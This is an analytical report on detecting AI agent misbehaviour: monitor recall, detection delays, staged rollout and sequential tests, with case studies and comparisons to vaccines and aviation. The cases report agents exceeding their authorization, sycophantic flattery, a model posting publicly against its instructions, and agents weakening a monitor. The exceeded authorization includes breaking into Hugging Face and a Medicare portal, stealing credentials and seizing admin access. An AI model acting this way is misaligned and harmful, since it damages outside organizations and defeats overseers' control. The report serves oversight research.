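With 80% recall, an average of 1.25 events occur up to and including the first one the monitor catches. The monitor catches the first event 80% of the time and at least one of the first three 99.2% of the time.

After that, events continue at the misbehavior rate times the exposure until the response ends. If N is the number of tasks a day, and T is the detection delay plus the response time in days, then

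expected events = 1/R + p × N × T.

For the imaginary company at full traffic, the total is 1.25 + 3 = 4.25 events. Perfect recall would prevent a quarter of an event, while cutting the three-day delay to one hour would prevent almost three. Once the monitor catches most events, shortening the delay therefore helps more than improving recall. At 5% recall, improving recall matters more, because the company should expect 20 events by the time it detects the first.

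The assumption of equal chances matters. Suppose the monitor flags every deletion but never recognizes a different failure that accounts for one event in five. Its average recall is still 80%, and the company will learn about the deletions from the first one. But the other failure will continue at 73 events a year until someone notices it by other means. The formula also does not hold when failures come in bursts, because hundreds of agents may fail together before anyone can respond to the first flag.

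### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A blocking monitor with the same recall prevents the harm from every event it detects, both before and during the response. The expected number of harmful events is then

(1 − R) × (1/R + p × N × T) = 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85.

The company still has to treat the monitor's first block as a warning and repair the agent. Without that repair, one event in five, or 73 a year, would get past the monitor.

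A blocking monitor must classify each action before its consequences are known, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for coding agents. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. A fast filter screens the rest, including shell commands and web requests, and a slower classifier that reasons about the user's intentions reviews whatever the filter flags. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%.

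If an agent takes 100 such actions in one task and the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic's system therefore lets the agent continue after a block, telling it why the action was refused and asking it to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a human, or ends the task if no human is available.

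An after-the-fact monitor can use more time and computation, and it can judge a whole sequence of actions that look harmless individually. Some systems combine the two approaches by watching a task as it runs and stopping it when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for public use of GPT-6 Astra. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the task continues, while a task that another company's software started through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. This approach can reduce the response time for one task to seconds, but a command to delete a folder may finish sooner than that.

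### What a small first stage changes

Now suppose the company uses an after-the-fact monitor and first releases the agent to 1% of its traffic. Each event still has an 80% chance of detection, so the expected number of events up to and including the first detected one is still 1.25. Events now occur once every 100 days on average, so the first detection takes an average of 125 days. A three-day response then adds only 0.03 expected events instead of 3. If the company keeps the agent at 1% until it detects the failure, the expected total falls from 4.25 to 1.28.

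Few companies would wait that long. A week at 1% of traffic has about a 7% chance of containing an event, and a 5.4% chance of containing one that the monitor detects. If the company moves to full traffic after a week with no detections, it will almost always discover the failure at full traffic, and three events will occur during the response, as before. The expected total is 4.09 events, so the week of staging prevents about a sixth of an event on average.

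Staged rollout helps much more against failures that are more common than the company expects. The table assumes 80% recall and three days from the first detected event to the end of the harmful activity.

| Misbehavior rate | Events up to first detection | Further events at 1% of traffic | Further events at full traffic | Chance of a detection in a week at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.25 | 30 | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
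| 1 in 1 million | 1.25 | 0.3 | 30 | 43% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.25 | 0.03 | 3 | 5.4% |

Staging also limits the harm from failures that affect many agents at once. If a shared trigger would make 700 agents fail together at full scale, about seven would fail at a stage where only 1% of agents are deployed.

These figures depend on early users resembling later ones. For Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand access for defensive work. This limits misuse, but a group chosen for its expertise may give the model very different tasks than the general public would. OpenAI would then learn little about failures that only ordinary users trigger.

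### When to expand and when to stop

The company should decide in advance what results would lead it to expand or stop the rollout. Its staff will want to check the results every day, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix, where developers often repeated a test that was valid only once. With normally distributed data, ten checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests remain valid however often staff check the results. Lindon and colleagues also point out that a test that ends only when it finds a problem may run forever on a good release, so it also needs a rule for accepting the release.

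The sequential probability ratio test has both rules. The company chooses a rate that it would accept, p₀, and a higher one that it would not, p₁. After n tasks and k confirmed events, it calculates

k × ln(p₁/p₀) − n × R × (p₁ − p₀).

The company stops the rollout if this score rises to 2.94 and expands it if the score falls to −2.94, which keeps the chance of each kind of wrong decision to about 5%.

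Suppose that at 1% of traffic the company would accept a misbehavior rate of one in a million tasks but not one in 100,000. If the monitor catches 80% of events, each day of 100,000 tasks lowers the score by 0.72, and each confirmed event raises it by 2.30. With no confirmed events, the company can expand the rollout after 4.1 days, and each confirmed event adds 3.2 days to the wait. A second confirmed event within the first 2.3 days, or a third within the first 5.5 days, stops the rollout.

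In later stages, the company can increase traffic tenfold and make both rates ten times stricter, which leaves the hold time unchanged.

| Stage | Tasks a day | Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Tasks needed with no events | Hold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 409,000 | 4.1 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 4.1 million | 4.1 days |
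| 100% | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 41 million | 4.1 days |

An agent that fails once in 10 million tasks has a 97% chance of completing the first stage without a confirmed event. It will probably pass the second stage too, since its rate is acceptable there. At full traffic, the rule stops it about 95% of the time, but on average only after about three days and three events. For a mild failure, it may be reasonable to accept that delay to avoid false alarms. If even one event is intolerable, the company should stop at the first confirmed one. The hold times then determine only how cautiously it expands the rollout.

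The hold also has to allow for the detection delay. If reviewers take a day to reach a flag, the most recent day's tasks can't yet count as clean, so the shortest hold becomes 5.1 days.

A company can also run the old and new versions side by side and assign users to them at random. An unusual day then affects both groups, so it is less likely to look like a fault in the new version. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a sequential test that compares counts of errors or other events in the two groups. This comparison suits mild failures and precursors (milder or failed versions of a serious misbehavior). It is less useful for an event that happens once in 10 million tasks, because both counts would usually be zero.

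Averages can also hide rare problems. At Netflix, the average delay before a video starts can stay the same while very long delays become more common, so Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions. Similarly, the average number of files deleted per task could look normal even if the agent occasionally deleted thousands.

### How well production classifiers work

The 80% recall in these calculations is an assumption. Recall in published tests of Claude Code's auto mode alone ranges from 19% to 94%, depending mainly on which cases the testers chose.

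| Test cases | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous actions | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate its most honest figure. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

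The 81% comes from an independent test summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. The monitor also blocked 19.8% of the authorized actions. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the kinds of action it does check, the classifier missed 70%.

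Tests can also help improve a monitor. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave some of the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

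Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block attempts to get a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system with 3.5% of the previous generation's computing overhead. A simple classifier called a linear probe reads the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In the imaginary service, that would mean 550,000 second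 checks and 5,000 refusals a day.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that answered at least six of eight test questions in substantial detail. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. The new system is probably stronger, but the evidence is weak because, at the old rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also measured how often determined people found an attack, which is very different from the misbehavior rate in ordinary use.

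Monitoring an agent's work from start to finish takes far more computing. OpenAI estimates that its system of classifiers and automated investigators uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although the figure varies widely between tasks.

### Failures that nobody has noticed

A classifier's high recall for weapons-related requests is little evidence that it will catch rare failures that a model starts on its own. Training it to recognize those requests doesn't train it to flag an agent that deletes a shared folder.

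Auto mode is more relevant, but even its test on real actions can't include failures that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports a similar check by OpenAI, whose monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If monitors tend to miss the failures that people miss, both checks overestimate recall.

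The imaginary company could look for missed events by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. If the monitor's recall were 80%, about one in 50 million of those transcripts would contain a missed event. The company could instead wait for events to come to light in other ways, such as customer complaints, and check whether the monitor had flagged them. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, it would need 14 such events, all of them flagged. At one event a day, collecting them would take at least two weeks, and the harm would continue during that time.

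A record with no alerts is therefore hard to interpret. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding tasks over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, but real use never triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. If the monitor reviewed 30 million tasks and caught every case of such behavior, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of one case in 10 million tasks, but no bound can be calculated without knowing the monitor's recall. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that the concept of intentional misbehavior itself makes monitors for it especially hard to test against an adversary.

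Recall can also change when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra broke safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's tests. A recall figure measured on the older model could easily overstate recall on the newer one.

### Tasks outside the monitor's reach

A monitor can flag only the tasks it receives. If it reviews a share c of tasks, has recall R on those tasks, and events are equally likely in all tasks, its effective recall is c × R. For example, a monitor with 80% recall that reviews a tenth of tasks detects 8% of events, so an average of 12.5 events occur up to and including the first detected one.

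Customers' privacy choices limit what a developer can learn from live use. When Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Customers who withhold their data may give agents access to more sensitive systems, so the comparison may not hold for them.

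Coverage also depends on the product. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code subscriptions. It remained optional for enterprise customers and people who used the model through the API or a cloud provider, though Anthropic planned to make it their default later. OpenAI, by contrast, added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involved tools.

Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts or the model's replies. A blocking monitor can still check each action as it happens, but nobody can review the exchange afterwards. Suppose that 30% of the imaginary company's traffic comes from such customers and that it has only an after-the-fact monitor. Its effective recall falls from 80% to 56%, and the expected number of events up to and including the first detected one rises to 1.8. If the failure happens only in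 those customers' systems, the company will have to rely on them to report it.

If the company runs the model itself, it can withdraw the model from all its customers at once, so detecting misbehavior in one place can protect everyone. The company loses this ability when cloud providers or customers run their own copies. Those operators have to pass on any warning and install the fix, and both steps take time.

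Developers who publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it, give up even more control. They can't monitor its use, switch it off or make anyone install a repaired version. In the formula for expected events, T then has no fixed limit. If outsiders ran a million tasks a day on the imaginary company's published model, about 36 events would occur each year for as long as they kept using it.

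A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still offer the model through its own service first. Two weeks at a tenth of the imaginary service's traffic would give the developer about a two-in-three chance of detecting the failure while it could still withdraw the model.

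## How quickly real incidents were caught in 2025 and 2026

The imaginary company took three days to recognize that a deleted folder was a real failure and stop the agents responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to measure the same interval in several real cases from 2025 and 2026. Recognizing the misbehavior took from three days to about three months or more, which was usually much longer than stopping it took.

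### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

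The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' approval despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

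The A/B test was a small live stage that should have caught this failure, because the failure was common. But in the test OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just started using as a reward in training. It now thinks this reward probably made the model more agreeable. Users' approval is a poor way to detect a model that is too agreeable, and a larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. As with calculator hacking, a modest test could have found the behavior if someone had been measuring it.

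OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users were back on the old version by April 29 and that paying users would follow later that day. Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the release, and the response took about two.

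This was fast partly because so many people could see the problem. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million at the time. If one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints. A failure that happens once in 10 million tasks does not produce nearly as many reports.

The rollback restored the old model but could not undo anything people had done on the new one's advice. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of affected conversations. The company has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

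### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI caught the failures of its long-running model while only a limited group inside the company had access. OpenAI had designed this model, which disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI says evaluations built for shorter tasks can miss what such a model does. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

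OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal messaging service, but entrants to the public machine-learning contest were instructed to post theirs publicly, and the model did that instead. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but nobody could take the method back once others had started to build on it. Six later records cite the posting, and they brought the number of training steps down from 3,030 to 2,890.

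In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, and restored it to a limited group once the company had new tests and a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user.

The monitor still missed some actions when OpenAI replayed earlier situations, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the mild outcome was partly luck. OpenAI could treat the command as a precursor, since it might do serious damage on a machine that other people depend on.

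In its account published on July 20, 2026, OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The account doesn't give dates for the first misbehavior, its detection or the pause, so readers can't calculate the detection delay or the response time. The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and publishing the details, but complained that the industry now expects models to be misaligned and responds only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned deployment.

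### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, before any release. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally. The main events are in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a message asking others for a missing file | Nobody is known to have noticed |
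| About May 26 | Agents used a shared message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents brought down a shared software service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
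| July 7–8 | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents gained wider access to OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
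| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

A team inside OpenAI had seen early signs more than six weeks before the attack, but no one understood their significance. The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and found that agents were using the message board, but staff let the run continue. When the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

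Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found on July 5 and 6, and the agents then found a different one. But the company restarted its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of one of its systems, which left little time to investigate why. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

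OpenAI also found, when it searched its training records, that unauthorized probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. These records existed before the evaluation and could have revealed the tendency, but OpenAI did not search them for this behavior until after the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack.

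Staff began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services. Under the company's new 30-minute rule, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets, if staff had treated the alert as serious enough for the rule to apply.

Full containment took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

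By then, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied private data, some of it to public locations, and Hugging Face could not make that data private again by replacing stolen passwords.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident and expanding its monitoring in response, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had acted, which did not happen on June 27.

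### Two searches prompted by the attack

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, and Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after seeing signs that models had reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

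The earliest incidents happened in April, so the longest detection delay was between 85 and 114 days. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, knew that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic thinks that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's real data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on. In another, an internal research model recognized that its target was real and stopped without being told to, though it had already broken into the system. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled cases.

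The public repository's automated security removed the malicious package after about an hour, by far the quickest removal in any of these cases, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to reach more of its infrastructure.

The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and they might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched. The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

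OpenAI was searching its own records too, and found that a model had entered an Australian government system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites without authorization in June and that it should have responded better. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces more of the statement. An experimental internal model that lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products had been working on a question about spending on medicines for skin conditions. It gained access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

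The most precise dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lays them out:

- The model entered the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian Eastern time, when it was still June 18 in the United States.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12.
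- On September 10, OpenAI sent an email to an address meant for security tips from the public.
- Services Australia's staff first saw the email on the afternoon of September 11.
- They confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five more to confirm it. The model's activity had ended long before, but the portal's weakness remained for anyone else to find. An incident involving an outside system has two detection delays, one ending when the developer can stop its agent and the other when the system's owner can fix the weakness. In this case, the second was more than a month longer than the first.

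The government itself had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's first description of the harm was also too mild. The company wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, less than three weeks later, OpenAI included credentials in its list of accessed material. An agency that relied on the email to set its priorities could have left those credentials in use.

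OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patient records, and officials quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* called the impact relatively minor. The portal's owner, like Hugging Face, could close the security gap and change the credentials but could not undo the copying.

### Why these incidents do not give a rate

One detection led to most of the others. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI then found that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search. OpenAI's follow-up review uncovered the Medicare case. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have discovered it from the July 19 alert, but the other cases could easily have stayed hidden for longer.

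An incident appears in the public record only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. If developers found half of all intrusions and victims independently noticed a quarter, three in eight would go undetected (0.5 × 0.75). The true shares are unknown, but Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had all missed what happened to them.

The record also leaves out the slowest detections. If half of all incidents took a month to find and the other half took two years, a record covering one year would contain only the first half, and the typical delay would appear to be a month. Very fast detections are missing too, because a company has little reason to publicize an action that its monitor blocked. The delays known so far could therefore be shorter or longer than is typical.

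Counting incidents by company is misleading for a similar reason. OpenAI and Anthropic searched large numbers of transcripts and published what they found. A company that never searches will have few incidents to disclose, however badly its agents behave.

The record may also be incomplete because of the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* covers two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026.

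Even with a complete list of incidents, estimating their rate would require knowing how much the models were used, and developers rarely publish that. Anthropic is an exception. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the imaginary service would have about 425 events a day. But Anthropic had asked the models to attack something in all six runs, and four of the runs came from the same exercise, so the six are hardly independent.

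OpenAI says the review that found the Medicare case covered billions of runs. A rate of one intrusion per billion runs would be more than 40,000 times lower than Anthropic's. Most of that gap is probably because the companies counted different kinds of runs. Anthropic looked only at cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet, while OpenAI's total includes a much wider range of training and evaluation.

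The Hugging Face incident shows how much the rate of misbehavior can vary even within one evaluation. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These results are a good reason not to apply a rate from one setting to another.

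### Detection delays and response times

The delays are more useful than the counts because they show how long a known failure could continue. If the imaginary company took 54 days to recognize its first failure, as OpenAI may have done in the Medicare case, it would expect 54 more events in that time at full traffic. Hiring enough people to stop the agents within an hour of recognition would hardly change that total.

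For GPT-4o, the response time runs until OpenAI completed the rollback. In several other cases, the harmful activity had ended before the developer recognized it, so the table also shows when the affected people or organizations knew about it. The message board and the attack on Hugging Face have separate rows because OpenAI saw signs of the message board long before the attack began.

| Case | Misbehavior began | Developer recognized it | Detection delay | Response time | Affected party knew |
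|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | 3 days | About 2 days | Within days, from their own use |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Not published |
| Message board at OpenAI | May 12, 2026 | July 19–20, despite earlier signs | About 10 weeks | 5.5 hours from the last alert until staff began stopping runs | OpenAI was itself affected |
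| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20 | 9 days | Attack had ended by July 13 | By July 16 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April 2026 (earliest) | July 24 | 85–114 days (longest) | Evaluations stopped on July 23 | July 27, for the two it reached |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | Up to 54 days | Access had already ended | September 11, confirmed September 15 |

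## What medicine, aviation and self-driving cars show

AI developers rarely publish how much their models are used, but health authorities count vaccine doses, aviation regulators count aircraft, and at least one self-driving company publishes its mileage. With those figures, we can compare what tests could prove before release with what happened afterwards.

### A vaccine risk that the trials could not settle

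In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus. The virus causes severe diarrhea and at the time killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide. According to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in trials before licensing developed intussusception, as did one of 4,633 infants who did not get the vaccine. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group 39% of the time.

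According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, later studies found that RotaShield caused about one extra case of intussusception for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review of the field, gives a range of one in 4,670 to one in 9,474. At one in 10,000, the trials should have produced about one extra case among their 10,054 vaccinated infants. Even if none of those infants had developed intussusception, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about one in 3,350, three times the one-in-10,000 rate, so the trials were too small to rule out this risk whatever their result. Infants also develop intussusception without any vaccine, and separating the extra cases from the ordinary ones takes more data than counting failures that have only one possible cause.

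The trials were still useful, because doctors learned from them what to look for. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and a federal advisory committee recommended watching for it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* adds that the national database of suspected vaccine reactions, VAERS, gained a search term for the condition. Doctors and parents can report cases to VAERS, and manufacturers must pass on any they hear about.

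The formal investigation began on May 27, 1999, after nine reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, according to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*. By July 7 there were 15 reports. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June 1, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose, so the number of reports was not alarming in itself. But CDC knew that many cases go unreported, so it looked at two other sources. Among patients of a health plan in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the result could have been chance. Preliminary data from Minnesota showed a similar rate in vaccinated infants.

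The evidence was not conclusive, but the sources were consistent, and in July CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. More data would arrive within months, and in most of the country the next rotavirus season was at least four months away, so a pause would do little harm. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

The monitoring worked despite very low recall. In the Northern California plan, 9,802 infants had received 16,627 doses, an average of 1.7 each. If the national ratio was similar, about 880,000 infants had received the vaccine by June, and about 90 of them had an extra case. With the ordinary cases expected in the week after a dose, the total would be about 100, of which VAERS received 15. A database that receives reports of roughly one case in seven can still reveal a problem when many people are exposed and someone has named the problem in advance. The 15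 reported infants all recovered, though eight needed surgery.

### Larger trials and a smaller risk

The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to run much larger trials. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that each trial had more than 60,000 infants, and RotaTeq's had about 70,000. If half of 60,000 infants receive the vaccine and none has a reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000, which was RotaShield's risk. In both trials, cases of intussusception were evenly divided between the vaccine and placebo groups.

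*Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pools 25 trials of several rotavirus vaccines. Within 31 days of a dose, there were 11 cases among 104,647 vaccinated infants and nine among 95,947 who received a placebo. The difference is about one extra case per 100,000, with a 95% interval from roughly eight fewer to ten more. Even with 200,000 infants, the pooled trials could only just rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's.

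Surveillance after licensing then found a smaller risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites studies from five countries, including the United States and Brazil, that found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase, so the results varied by population. To have an 80% chance of detecting two extra cases per 100,000, a trial would need about 4 million infants in each group. The larger trials were therefore good protection against a repeat of the known failure, but only widespread use could reveal a risk a few times smaller.

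Withdrawing a product also deprives people of its benefits. After RotaShield was withdrawn, it took another eight years of research before new vaccines reached the market. In the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year, avoiding one bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants was a strong reason to stop using the vaccine. The same decision is much harder to defend for countries where the virus killed many more children. An AI developer that withdraws a useful model over a rare failure may face a similar trade-off.

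### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers work to a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Software-reliability researchers found in the 1990s that testing alone can't demonstrate a rate that low.

Engineers instead rely heavily on analyzing the design. They list the ways each part can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and calculate which combinations would be catastrophic. Suppose that an aircraft is in danger only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in 10 billion hours. Nobody could test the pair long enough to confirm that rate, but 300,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for each sensor. The result depends on the failures being independent and the list of them being complete. The calculation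 can also be badly wrong if one of the parts is a person.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the airflow. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a design that relied on a single sensor, with the pilots as the backup. Boeing had identified the possibility of false sensor data but left it out of its analysis of single and multiple failures. When it later changed MCAS during flight testing, it did not redo that analysis.

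Boeing also had evidence that pilots were a weak backup. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance indicates that pilots should recognize and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

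### Why the warning did not prevent a second crash

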